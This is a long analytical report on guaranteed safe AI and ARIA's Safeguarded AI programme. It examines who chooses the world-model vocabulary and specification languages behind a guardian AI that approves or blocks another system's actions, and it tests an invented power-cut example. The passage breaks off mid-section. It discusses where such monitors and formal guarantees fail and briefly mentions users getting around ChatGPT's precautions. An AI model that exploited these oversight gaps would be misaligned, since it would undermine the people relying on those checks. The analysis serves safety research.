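# Who controls the vocabulary and formal language of AI safety specifications

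## World models, specifications and the people who write them

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of engineering proposals under which an AI system may act only when somebody can produce a quantitative argument, ideally a mathematical proof, that its effects will stay within agreed limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They were dissatisfied with the usual way of testing advanced AI systems, in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour and the developer fixes whatever they find. Such testing cannot show that no faults remain. Users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. For AI systems that could do serious damage, they want something closer to what regulators demand of aircraft and nuclear power stations, where the builder has to make a positive case for safety.

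In one version of the idea, a guardian AI permits or blocks the actions that another AI system proposes. ARIA, the British research agency that funds work on this design, calls the guardian a gatekeeper. The design is still at the research stage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says the formal models this design needs are hard to construct, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists them again as a research area.

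### The three parts

A *world model* is a formal description of how the relevant part of the world behaves and responds to an AI system's actions. A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof or computes a bound to show that the system meets the specification.

The world model is there because most of what people care about happens after the output. Without one, a rule can only relate inputs to outputs ("never print this password"). A rule that forbids an outcome, such as somebody getting hurt, needs a description that connects the output to its consequences.

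An appendix by Dalrymple and colleagues puts the scheme in symbols, which are worth a minute because they show where the choices lie. Start with a set S of world states, a set A of actions and a set O of observations. A policy π is the rule by which the AI system picks actions, given what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next:

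m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

Here Δ stands for "probability distributions over" and P for "sets of". The model can return a set of distributions to allow for Knightian uncertainty, which no single probability can justifiably describe. The specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, for example the worst-case probability that something forbidden happens. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the number falls in a permissible set, such as all values below 0.001.

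The specification takes the policy and the world model as inputs, but not the world itself, so every guarantee of this kind is relative to the world model. Engineers have long made this point about ordinary software. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

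Some of the gap between model and world is easy to account for. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, and a proof covers 100 steps, confidence in the result should be at least (1 − 0.001)^100, or about 90 per cent. But this discount covers only errors in the model's predictions, not cases where the specification holds in both the model and reality and someone is harmed in a way it doesn't mention.

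### Ontology, specification language, meta-ontology

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes an *ontology* as a list of the kinds of entities in the world and their possible relationships. In this subject the word means little more than "vocabulary". An ontology is like the set of boxes on a paper form, since nobody can file a fact for which there is no box.

A *specification language* is a formal notation for stating requirements about the things a world model represents. Temporal logic, a common choice, adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Probabilistic versions also allow "with probability at least 0.99". Some notations can express requirements that others can't. A reward function, which scores an AI system's behaviour with a number, typically cannot express a counterfactual requirement such as "nobody ends up worse off than if the system had done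 nothing". Which notation would be good enough for safety in general is an open question. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records participants asking how one language could combine absolute rules with statistical ones, and how any language could capture something as abstract as whether people feel safe.

A *meta-ontology* is a framework in which many different ontologies can be defined. Dalrymple's two examples are the Semantic Web, in which everything is a thing linked to other things by named relations, and ordinary differential equations, in which everything is a quantity that changes at a rate depending on other quantities. Temperatures and voltages fit comfortably into differential equations, but promises and legal rights do not. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 restatement of the same programme, Ammann wants a substrate that can host many modelling languages at once,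 arguing that hard-coding any single one would limit the applications too early. A broad meta-ontology expands what a designer could put in a model, but someone still has to put it there.

### A power cut

This example and its numbers are invented. A region has two districts, north and south, with 1,000 households each. When electricity runs short, an AI system draws up plans for cutting power, and a guardian AI approves or blocks each plan. Every household draws one kilowatt, so disconnecting 100 households saves 0.1 megawatts. In the south, 20 households depend on medical equipment at home.

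For each hour, the first world model records only the megawatts cut in the north, *n*, and in the south, *s*. A grid engineer could defend this choice because she can use the two numbers to check whether the cuts cover the shortage, and because a coarser model is often easier to verify.

Stakeholders who care about equal treatment can get a rule out of it. "In every hour, the cuts in the two districts differ by at most 0.1 megawatts" becomes, in temporal logic,

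G(|n − s| ≤ 0.1)

where G means "at every moment". The verifier can check any plan against that.

The rule "no household that depends on medical equipment loses power for more than an hour" can't be stated using only *n* and *s*. Suppose plans A and B, for the same evening, each cut 0.2 megawatts in the north and 0.2 in the south for three hours. The 200 southern households that lose power include none of the 20 that depend on medical equipment under plan A, and all 20 under plan B. The model records *n* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2 for both plans, so any formula over *n* and *s* that is true of plan A is also true of plan B, and the guardian AI has to approve both or block both. A more sophisticated logic wouldn't help, because the model doesn't record which households lose power. This report will describe such a harm as not *expressible* over the model.

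Stakeholders could demand *s* = 0, a blunt workaround that protects the 20 households by sparing the whole south. Dalrymple and colleagues call rules of this type conservative, meaning sufficient for safety but not necessary. This rule would restrict the shortages that a permissible plan can cover. If the equal-treatment rule stays in force, the limit is 0.1 megawatts; if it is dropped, the north takes every cut and the limit is 1 megawatt. Somebody would also have to think of the 20 households in the first place, without help from the model.

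The definition of guaranteed safe AI doesn't rule out this omission, because it requires the world model to cover only those future effects of the system and its environment that are "relevant to the safety specification". A specification written in terms of *n* and *s* doesn't mention medical equipment, so effects on medical equipment aren't relevant to it, and the two-number model meets the requirement.

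### Choosing terms, stating requirements, setting numbers

Three different acts went into that example, and people often run them together under the word "specification".

Somebody chose the terms, which are megawatts by district and by hour. In the symbols above, this is the choice of S, which the formal definition takes as given. Somebody also stated a requirement in those terms, which is the choice of ψ. The requirement was equal treatment, but it could have been a cap on total cuts. Finally, somebody set the numbers, such as 0.1 megawatts instead of 0.3, or the highest acceptable probability of breaking the rule.

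Here, *designers* are the people who choose the ontology and the specification language, and *stakeholders* are the people who supply preferences, thresholds and priorities within them. One person can hold both roles. A machine may also do part of the designer's work, since *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build their own symbolic abstraction of the environment as they learn.

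Proposals for public input tend to apply it to the requirements and the numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues call for collective deliberation on the "societal risk criteria" that the specification encodes. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a sketch of a closely related design, goes further and gives stakeholders a bargaining procedure. A solver calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each candidate policy, then selects a compromise that nobody could improve on for themselves without making somebody else worse off. This is a serious attempt at fairness, but the preference specifications behind the candidate policies are stated relative to the formal world model. If that model were the two-number one, the 20 households could take full part in the bargaining and still have no way to state their main concern.

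Software for turning plain language into logic has the same limit. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, treats specification as the entry point of the safety pipeline and lists several tools that turn requirements in ordinary English into temporal-logic formulas. These tools help people who can't write logic to state requirements, but none of them can translate "ventilator" into a formula over *n* and *s*. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that translating human intent into machine-checkable form is not yet a recognisable engineering discipline, so there is little settled practice for catching this sort of failure.

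The three acts can't always be kept apart, as the definition of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues offer as a starting point shows. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a *default utility* and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. The default is the "normal" level of welfare for the situation, and it is part of the model. If a modeller sets the default for an evening of shortage at the welfare of a household that loses power for two hours, then by definition a two-hour cut harms nobody. That number is contestable, but it is inside the world model, where a stakeholder consulted about risk thresholds might never see it.

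### Who has the greater say?

If stakeholders decide everything that can be stated, but designers decide what can be stated, who has the greater say?

The argument that designers hold control is that they can keep a topic out of a specification without outvoting anyone. Political scientists call this *agenda power*, the influence that comes from fixing which options others may consider. The designer who recorded only megawatts made it impossible for anyone to specifically forbid cutting power to the 20 households, though she did not decide that they should lose it and may well not have noticed the effect of her choice.

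The argument that stakeholders control the vocabulary is that they can send back a world model that can't express what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model must be fine-grained enough to express the specifications "we are interested in", which implies that the wanted specifications come before the model. Dalrymple, on the other hand, writes that to define a specification one must first define a mathematical model of the environment. I don't think these claims conflict, since the first is about what a model is for and the second is about the order in which formal objects get built. But neither settles how much the designers' choice of terms matters in practice. That depends on whether somebody outside the design team can demand a new term, how much effort that takes, and how late in the process they can do it. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation of Dalrymple's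 proposals, includes a separate "agenda-setting system" that determines which physical phenomenon enters the world model next and which moral requirement gets formalised next. If the queue is long enough, the items at the end of it are, in practice, almost excluded.

This would matter less if a person applied the rule. A control-room official whose written instructions mention only megawatts can still disconnect a different street if a resident calls to say that her father is on a ventilator. A guardian AI that checks plans against *n* and *s* cannot take the call into account. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes the general point that every machine check tests an artefact against a stated property, so no such check can detect the flaw when the requirement omits the case, and only the owner of the requirement is in a position to judge it.

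*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) makes a related argument about nuclear weapons. In 1960 an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. The officers on duty doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, which the radar system had no way to take into account. Smith argued that no one could sleep more easily if automatic launch systems, which would leave no time for such doubts, were proven correct. Peter Ladkin calls this a drastic conclusion to draw about verification. For this section, it is enough that the officers could use facts that the system's designers had not provided for.

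Monitoring the system while it runs does not obviously close the gap. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a backup if they appear. Under plan B, though, a monitor that measures only power would record 0.2 megawatts in the north and 0.2 in the south, exactly as predicted. Some designs do stop when they encounter something unlisted. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes AI agents for industry whose queries about a piece of equipment reach the database only if the ontology contains that equipment. That safeguard works because the query names the missing equipment, whereas a plan to cut 0.2 megawatts doesn't name the people it affects.

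Human discretion has its own faults. The official might spare her friends' street as readily as the ventilator, and leave no record of why. With a formal specification, outsiders can at least read the assumptions and challenge them before anything runs, which Dalrymple and colleagues count among the main benefits of their approach. But while a district nurse would spot the problem in a minute if the specification had two variables, she probably would not if it had ten thousand and was written in a notation she can't read.

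## Finding where the vocabulary is chosen, and by whom

The engineer who recorded only *n* and *s* left out 20 households with a single decision. A working guardian AI would depend on many such decisions, made by different people over several years. Few of them would be in a document headed "vocabulary", so anyone who wants to contest them has to find them first. One might be in a call for research proposals, another in a database schema, and a third might be a default value that somebody typed in to get the program to run.

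### Seven choices and five questions

Seven choices settle most of what a safety specification can mention. The power cut supplies an example of each.

1. The modelling framework, which is the kind of mathematics the modellers use for everything else, such as differential equations for the flow of electricity.
2. The entities and variables. The model might contain megawatts by district, or households, or people.
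3. The level of detail. A model can contain households and still lump them into blocks of 200, or record power by the hour and miss a ten-minute interruption.
4. The boundary between what is in the model and what is outside it. If the ambulance service is outside, a plan that cuts power to the ambulance depot looks no worse than any other.
5. The treatment of human behaviour. People without power may drive to their relatives or run a petrol generator indoors. A modeller can represent them as a fixed demand for electricity, as a random process, or as agents who respond to what the controller does.
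6. The time horizon. A model that ends when the power returns leaves out a hospital admission the next morning.
7. The specification language. It settles, for instance, whether anyone can write a rule that compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

The questions to ask about each choice are what people chose, who chose it, when, what else they could have chosen, and who could have objected. A person could have objected only if they knew about the choice, understood it, and had somewhere to send a complaint while the choice was still easy to change.

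The easiest method is to work backwards from a finished rule, such as G(|n − s| ≤ 0.1), by listing its symbols and finding the file that defines each one. The edit history of that file should give a name and a date. For a missing term, such as "household with medical equipment", the questions are where somebody would have had to add it and who had permission to do so. Sometimes nobody made a choice, and the model uses hourly steps only because the meters report hourly. That may be easy to change, since nobody is attached to it, or very expensive if it requires new meters.

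### The agenda-setting system

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme grew out of Dalrymple's 2022 sketch, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which included a separate component for deciding what to formalise. This *agenda-setting system* helps human representatives agree which principles and outcomes are "even on the table" for negotiation. The queue of phenomena and moral requirements comes from *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote in 2023 and Dalrymple proofread.

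Under the 2022 description, a requirement can be excluded from discussion, while under the 2023 description it may qualify but be delayed. An investigator would therefore want to see the list of rejected items in the first kind of system and the ranking rule in the second. In both, someone has to pick the representatives. Kolly and Segerie leave open whether these would speak for countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how much weight each would get.

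The sketch handles record-keeping well. AI services would draft the ontology and humans would review it, much as programmers review one another's code. A version-control system would log every edit, which stakeholders had approved it, and which disagreements they had agreed to leave unresolved. With such a log, most of the five questions would take an afternoon to answer. Preferences would be kept in a separate log, and people would have to revise them whenever the part of the world model they refer to changed. The sketch doesn't require anyone to extend the world model when a new preference is added.

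Stakeholders may be unable to use their right of review, because the world model would rest on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoning with sets of probability distributions. Kolly and Segerie report an estimate by Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, that three people in the world fully understood the series of articles setting it out. They also mention software that aims to make such mathematics usable by non-mathematicians. Without a tool like this, a stakeholder's approval in the log would mean very little.

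In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the sketch saying that his ARIA programme had largely replaced it. The programme's technical areas don't include an agenda-setting system. The directors set the agenda themselves by deciding what to fund and in what order.

### What ARIA asked for first

ARIA's *Funded projects*, the agency's public list of research teams, puts the programme's funding at £59m. Dalrymple planned the calls for proposals in this order: mathematical theory, a small first phase for applications, machine learning, the software backend, the human interface, and "sociotechnical integration", meaning research on how affected people and institutions would govern the results.

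The theory teams' job is to define the languages in which people, and later AI systems, will write world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA expects them to produce a single definition about as long as a dissertation. It says that once these representations are in place, the other parts of the programme will produce the world models and safety specifications. The fields ARIA names are dynamical systems, imprecise probability, category theory (the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them), type theory and proof theory. Typical project titles are "Event Structures as World Models" and "Doubly Categorical Systems Logic: A theory of specification languages". David Corfield, an independent researcher, has a project on philosophical applied category theory. ARIA does not mention law, medicine or social science among the fields it sought.

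The mathematicians' background matters less than who checks that their languages suit the people who will depend on them. Dalrymple intended to judge the theory teams largely by how much they built on one another's results, and partly by subjective review, but to judge the human interface by reviews from users across the programme. A specification language that other theorists adopt would therefore count as a success even if a district nurse could not express her concern in it.

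Dalrymple's programme issued its sociotechnical call on 15 October 2024, offering £3.4m to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. The deadline was 2 January 2025 and the planned start was March 2025, about nine months after the programme began. A separate call, expected around late 2026, was to offer another £1m for evaluating effects on society. The £3.4m is a little under 6 per cent of the programme's £59m budget, and the two calls together are about 7.5 per cent. Budget shares are weak evidence of influence, because a citizens' panel costs far less to run than a large model costs to train. The start date is better evidence, because it meant that the people studying what the public wants from a specification would join after others had begun to define what a specification is.

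The call's example problems include how to help people deliberate about acceptable risk, how to bargain between irreconcilable preferences, and how to keep research organisations accountable. None of them is about who should pick the variables, though ARIA invited other ideas. One suggested tool, the *societal risk curve*, comes with a variable already chosen. It plots how often accidents of a given severity happen, with severity measured by the number of people killed. Regulators use such curves for nuclear power and aviation. If officials used them to consult the public about power cuts, people could say how many deaths were too many, but they couldn't use the curves to object to three hours of fear beside a ventilator running on its battery.

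### Who else could influence the design

A fair amount of evidence suggests that ARIA's theorists did not set the terms alone. Dalrymple originally planned to make the call for applications last, but after feedback on the first version of his plan, published in February 2024, he moved it to second so that people with real problems could shape the requirements sooner. Under the sociotechnical call, applicants could advise on what the modelling tools should let people do, or supply algorithms for the tools to run. Dalrymple also wanted processes for diverse groups of stakeholders to make go/no-go decisions about any deployment.

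These concessions vary in strength. The early applications money was for entrepreneurs and existing organisations that wanted to build products, and their first task was to understand "customer needs". The customer for a power-cut planner is probably the grid operator, who was already content with *n* and *s*. The advisory role is optional, since in the call under Dalrymple, teams "might" provide input. A go/no-go decision gives a panel real power, and designers who expect a refusal may well add a missing term to avoid it. But a panel that wants the controller and objects to one omission must either reject the whole controller or accept it as it is.

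The stronger reply is that the application teams, not the theorists, are supposed to choose entities such as megawatts or households, with help from domain experts and AI assistants. Dalrymple asked the theorists for a meta-ontology so that nobody would fix a list of entities at the start.

This may make the choice harder for outsiders to see. Dalrymple's plan makes the theory and tooling public by default, through open-source code and open-access papers, but application teams own the models they build for particular industries. A resident could download the definition of the specification language but might have no right to read the model of her own electricity supply. If a guardian AI built with ARIA's tools leaves out the 20 households, an engineer at a company is more likely to have caused the omission than a category theorist in Edinburgh.

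### Choices inside the technical definitions

Some choices don't appear in any call for proposals because they are part of a definition or a selection criterion. Dalrymple's example of a safety specification limits the probability that the AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. This kind of counterfactual rule is attractive because it keeps a controller from being blamed for every misfortune, but somebody has to decide what "nothing" means. If the whole grid would have failed that evening without the controller, all 20 households would have lost power anyway, so disconnecting them would not count as harm. If "nothing" instead means the old procedure, in which a control-room official spares the street with the ventilator, disconnecting them would count as harm.

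Dalrymple addresses the time horizon in half a sentence, asking for safety guarantees that are "domain-specific" and "finite-horizon". In the 2022 sketch, a founding coalition might have set the horizon at some number of decades. In the ARIA plan, whoever models the domain would presumably set it. There is a good engineering reason for finite horizons, since they make proofs feasible, but a modeller who picks 24 hours instead of a month is also deciding which consequences count.

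For early applications, Dalrymple wanted problems with settled science, good measurements and reasonably predictable behaviour, and either no systemic bias in the data or a plan for dealing with it. In a footnote, he warned that in areas such as crime, both a model's parameters and its structure can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice. He also wanted specifications to focus on harm that arises from within the system. These criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but they mean that the tools mature on problems where people disagree least about the terms. A good record there may later lead somebody to use them on problems where people disagree a lot.

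### The pivot of November 2025

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple describes how he came to abandon the machine-learning part of the programme. He had concluded that he would probably fund none of the applicants, because general-purpose AI models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. He mentioned this to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked whether they could stop the selection. The chief executive agreed on a call. Dalrymple also widened the toolkit's intended scope from controlling physical systems to software, hardware, groups of interacting AI agents and "more informal knowledge".

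This record is unusually good on four of the five questions, giving the decision, the people, the reasons and the alternative. On the fifth, who could have objected, it names four people, all inside the agency. ARIA gives its directors this freedom on purpose, and a committee might have spent the money on work that was already out of date. Still, the range of things the languages are meant to describe changed considerably over a few conversations.

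By May 2026 Ammann was programme director and had set out the consequences in a new thesis. She moved the £18m intended for machine learning into tooling, more than five times the first sociotechnical budget. She judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and turned the programme towards verification tools that make society more resilient, with cybersecurity as the first application. The programme ends in 2027. It is now more useful as evidence of how a vocabulary for guardian AIs might develop than as a reason to expect one.

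For now, the pivot makes the choice of entities less contentious. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, and few members of the public have strong views on how to describe a data packet. But Ammann's list of possible later applications includes energy dispatch and medical triage, where the choice of entities matters a great deal. She compares the programme's highest ambition to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and the SQL database ecosystem built on it. If the programme achieved that, people who had never heard of ARIA would be using its framework long after anyone could raise an objection with the original teams.

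Newcomers also have fewer ways to take part than before. Ammann says the tooling budget, which covers theory and sociotechnical work, is fully committed and only money for applications remains, so it is unclear whether the £1m call for evaluating effects on society will go ahead. Anyone can still read and criticise the open-source code, and Ammann lists contestability among the problems sociotechnical work should address.

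### A driving ontology built from traffic law

The same inspection can be applied to a smaller project whose designers write down their assumptions. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for specifying how an automated car should behave. The method is a design-stage tool, not a guardian AI, but its designers face the same choices.

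Salem and colleagues start from documents that express what people need from the car. They turn these into facts and rules in an ontology, use software to check that the rules are consistent, and ask experts whether the resulting behaviour is right. In their example of a pedestrian crossing, they observe that passengers may want the car to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians may want it to slow down early. However, they take these stakeholders' needs from a section of the German road traffic regulation and its administrative guideline, and they consulted legal experts and systems engineers rather than passengers or pedestrians.

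Under the first set of rules, roughly, a pedestrian near a valid crossing intends to cross, and the car stops for a pedestrian who intends to cross. The designers therefore inferred intention from position. In their first scenario, the pedestrian stands at the crossing and the car stops. In the second, she steps into the road between the car and the crossing. The ontology divides the surroundings into zones, and her zone does not count as "near" the crossing. The software therefore keeps the car in its lane at the same speed, and the car hits her.

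The rules were consistent, so no consistency check would have found the fault. The designers found it by trying a second scenario and looking at the result. They then removed the condition about location, citing German court decisions that in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross outside the markings. They acknowledge that this made the concept of an intention to cross vaguer. Because they had written down the assumption that position reveals intention, they knew which line to change.

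Using law as the source has advantages. Traffic law, unlike a list of variables that a modelling team drew up in a week, comes out of a public process, and courts have tested its terms against real accidents. The method also allows for social and ethical sources, but the example leaves out needs that no legislator has written down. A blind pedestrian, for instance, might want the car to signal audibly that it is waiting for her, but signalling is not among the example's seven basic manoeuvres, which include stopping, keeping lane and passing. Salem and colleagues took that list from an earlier publication by other engineers, so it was chosen by people outside the project. Inherited vocabulary is probably common, which is a good reason to trace each term back past the people now using it.

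### When nobody kept a record

ARIA publishes its plans and the driving researchers documented their assumptions, but specifications for today's AI agents are often less well documented. In *The Missing Layer* (July 2026), Satyam Kumar and Saurabh Jha looked at agent frameworks, policy languages and published training specifications. They found no shared vocabulary, no agreed design principles, no standards for combining specifications from different teams, and no settled practices for governing them. Typically, they say, a specification is a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model) that individual engineers change as they see fit, without version control, review or sign-off. There may therefore be no record of when a term entered the prompt or who approved it. Their finding is a plausible first impression rather than a measurement, because they chose which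 systems to examine and left a structured survey for a later paper.

Two of the six principles they propose would make the five questions much easier to answer. *Traceability* means every decision to block or allow an action leads back to a particular version of a particular clause. *Governability* means every specification has an owner and a process for changing it. Kumar and Jha are building a prototype along these lines for AI agents that load data into warehouses, but have reported no measured results.

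A specification can carefully document who approved it and still use a poor vocabulary. One of their illustrative specifications governs an AI system that advises clinicians on doses of medicine. It names a clinical safety committee as the responsible authority and requires the signatures of the medical director and the head of information security. Its check for dangerous prescriptions covers the patient's allergies and current medicines but not pregnancy or kidney function, either of which can make an ordinary dose dangerous. The example is only a sketch, and a real committee would very likely catch this omission. But the signatures record who approved the rule, and an investigator would still have to ask who decided which facts about a patient the rule could use.

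### The choices at ARIA

ARIA's directors and theorists settled the framework and the specification language early and in public, so those choices are the easiest to trace. Application teams still have to make most of the choices that most directly affect people's lives.

| Choice | What ARIA chose | Who and when | Alternatives | Who could have objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling framework | One common framework, built on category theory, for many modelling languages | Dalrymple before and after a workshop in December 2023, then the theory teams; Ammann reaffirmed it in 2026 | A single hard-coded ontology or modelling language | Workshop participants, readers of the February 2024 plan, the theory teams |
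| Entities and variables | No general list; each application needs its own | Application teams with domain experts and AI assistants, project by project | Different for each application | Customers and operators; the public only if the team shows them the model |
| Level of detail | Whatever is relevant to the task | Application teams, project by project | Coarser or finer models of the same system | People who audit the model |
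| Boundary | Early preference for settled science, good data and harm from within the system; cybersecurity first since the pivot | Dalrymple in 2024 and 2025, Ammann in 2026 | Areas with disputed science or biased data | Readers of the 2024 plan; for the pivot, a few people inside ARIA |
| Human behaviour | No fixed treatment; the candidate languages include random processes and games | Dalrymple drew up the candidates; application teams will choose | Fixed demand, random process, or agents who respond | Domain experts and people who audit the model |
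| Time horizon | Finite, with a length that depends on the domain | Dalrymple in 2024; application teams would set the length | The bound of some decades in the 2022 sketch | Whoever the application team consults |
| Specification language | Probabilistic temporal logic with counterfactual comparisons, for example against doing nothing | Dalrymple in 2024, the theory teams, Ammann in 2026 | Rules about inputs and outputs only, which Dalrymple thought too weak for physical safety | The theory teams; sociotechnical teams, as optional advisers, from the planned start in March 2025 |

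## Testing what the world model cannot describe

Once an investigator knows who chose the variables, she can check what their choice left out. For this she needs the *abstraction map*, the function that sends each detailed state of the world to the coarser state the model records. In the power-cut example, the map takes a full house-by-house account of an evening and returns only the hourly values of *n* and *s*, the megawatts cut in the north and the south.

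### Two situations, one model state

Let W be the set of detailed situations, M the set of model states and f : W → M the abstraction map. A specification over the model is a function ψ that takes a model state and returns a verdict, such as "permit" or "block". The guardian AI's verdict on a situation w is therefore ψ(f(w)).

If situations w₁ and w₂ map to the same state, so that f(w₁) = f(w₂), then every specification ψ gives them the same verdict, ψ(f(w₁)) = ψ(f(w₂)), because a function has only one value for each input.

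The proof doesn't depend on the notation used for ψ. A temporal logic can't distinguish two evenings with the same numbers in every hour, because its formulas describe sequences of states and both evenings produce the same sequence. Adding probabilities doesn't help, since the model gives the same forecast from the same state.

The result also shows when a model has enough detail. Some ψ matches a given harm if and only if, whenever f sends several situations to the same state, either all of them involve the harm or none do. A particular specification language may still be unable to express that ψ, as the next section discusses.

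Plans A and B from the power-cut example fail this condition. The map f sends both to the same state, but only plan B disconnects the 20 households with medical equipment, so no ψ can permit A and block B.

These two plans are not a freak case. There are more than 10²¹⁵ ways to choose 200 households from the 1,000 in the south, and the model records all of them as *s* = 0.2. If a planner chose at random, the probability of sparing all 20 would be

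(800/1000) × (799/999) × … × (781/981) ≈ 0.011

or about 1 per cent. On average, four of the 20 would lose power. A planner with no ill will towards anyone would almost always produce a plan that breaks the rule stakeholders wanted, and the guardian AI would have no way to tell.

A tester should look for two ways around the result. The first is through the description of actions. If plans list the switches to be opened, somebody could write a rule against opening switch 14, even though the model's states contain only megawatts. That rule would protect the 20 households for as long as they all got their power through switch 14. The tester should therefore apply the map to everything the specification can refer to, including actions.

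The other is to keep a more detailed model behind the coarse one. If the detailed model contains households, a verifier can take *s* = 0.2 to mean any 200 southern households and check the worst case. It would block both A and B, which is wasteful but safe. Dalrymple defends coarse models this way in the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, his summary of how his design would handle each problem. He expects AI systems to learn most of the coarse models, and says their probability bounds could still be sound relative to the detailed model. If the bounds were too loose to justify confidence in a controller, nobody would release it. This argument covers only harms that the detailed model describes, so the tester should test on the most detailed model available.

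### The paired-situations test

The test has three steps.

1. Ask stakeholders for pairs of situations that they judge differently, described in their own words and otherwise as alike as possible.
2. Run both situations through the abstraction map. Somebody other than the modeller should do this, working from a written description of the map.
3. Record every pair that comes out the same.

Nurses, complaint files, accident inquiries and court judgments are likely sources of pairs. If nobody can produce a written description of the map, stakeholders can't know what the model's states stand for, which is already an important finding.

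Here is the test applied to the two-number model, with invented pairs.

| Acceptable | Worse | What the model records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 southern households lose power, none with medical equipment | 200 southern households lose power, including all 20 with medical equipment | *s* = 0.2 for both | Coincide |
| Three groups of 200 southern households lose power for an hour each | One group of 200 loses power for three hours | *s* = 0.2 in every hour for both | Coincide |
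| The operator warns people a day ahead | The operator gives no warning | The same megawatts for both | Coincide |
| A cut on a mild evening | The same cut at −10°C | The same megawatts for both | Coincide |
| Each district loses 0.2 megawatts | The south loses 0.4 megawatts and the north none | *n* = 0.2, *s* = 0.2 against *n* = 0, *s* = 0.4 | Differ |

If the two situations in a pair have the same description in the model, no rule over that model can separate them. A difference in description proves much less, because it may come from an incidental detail. Suppose ventilators drew extra power, so that plan B showed up as *s* = 0.21. A rule against 0.21 would separate the pair, but it would also block harmless plans and miss a plan that disconnected all 20 ventilators and slightly fewer of the other homes. The tester should therefore vary the incidental details and count a harm as covered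 only if no acceptable version has the same description as a harmful one.

When a pair coincides, the obvious repair is to add a variable. Let *d* be the number of medically dependent households that have had no power for more than an hour. Plan A now gives *d* = 0 throughout and plan B reaches *d* = 20, so the missing rule can be written as G(*d* = 0). This fixes one row of the table and leaves three. Pairs outside the table can still coincide. If *d* reaches 1 on each of 20 evenings, the model can't distinguish 20 long outages at one household from one at each of 20 households. No finite list of variables will separate every pair, so the designers eventually have to stop adding variables and publish the pairs they have decided to leave unseparated.

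If a tester draws 59 pairs at random from a large complaints file and none coincides, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the pairs in the file coincide, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

### What the test misses

That confidence covers only what is in the file, and people don't complain about harms they haven't thought of. For example, before doctors linked asbestos to lung disease, no stakeholder would have offered a pair of buildings that differed only in their insulation.

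Dalrymple's partial answer is to show people the simulated consequences of plans and use their reactions to find safety properties that the drafters forgot. This should work well when the model contains the relevant variable and nobody thought to write a rule about it, but it can't work when the variable is missing. A simulation built on *n* and *s* would show people identical evenings for plans A and B. Simulations therefore have to draw on material from outside the model, such as street maps and hospital records, to reveal what the model leaves out.

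The written map may also differ from the one in use. A household counts as medically dependent because a clerk ticked a box or because software recognised a pattern in its electricity use, and either could be wrong. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, discuss the same difficulty with "pedestrian" and cite evidence that rules can only partly specify such human categories, so examples are needed too. This matters for assurance because, by their estimate, about half of the verification and testing methods in the car industry's main safety standard can't be used on a software component with no specification, even if engineers can interpret how it works.

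Finally, some coincidences are deliberate. A stakeholder might judge a power cut by the religion of the people who lose power. If the model has no variable for religion, he can't write that preference into a rule, but nobody can write a rule against religious discrimination either. A coincidence is a reason to ask the designers for an explanation, but it doesn't prove they made a mistake.

### Verdicts of harm depend on the variables

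Many proposed safety rules forbid an AI system from *causing* harm, so a tester also needs pairs that differ in what caused the outcome. The choice of variables has a less obvious effect here, because it can change whether an event counts as a cause of the outcome even when the model includes both.

A causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) separate the objective part of such a model from the subjective part. Once a modeller has picked the variables, the world determines which equations are right, and people can in principle check them by intervening. But there may be no objectively right set of variables.

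*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses these models to define harm much as Dalrymple and colleagues do, by a default level of welfare and a better alternative. The same causal test is used to determine whether the event led to the bad outcome and whether an alternative would have led to a better one. The analyst changes the event in the model and checks whether the outcome changes, and may hold any other variables at their actual values while doing so.

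Suppose a controller disconnects a household at six o'clock. At five past six a fault brings down the line, which would have left the household without power anyway. A simple model has three variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- C: the controller disconnects the household
- F: the line has a fault
- D: the household loses power, where D = max(C, F)

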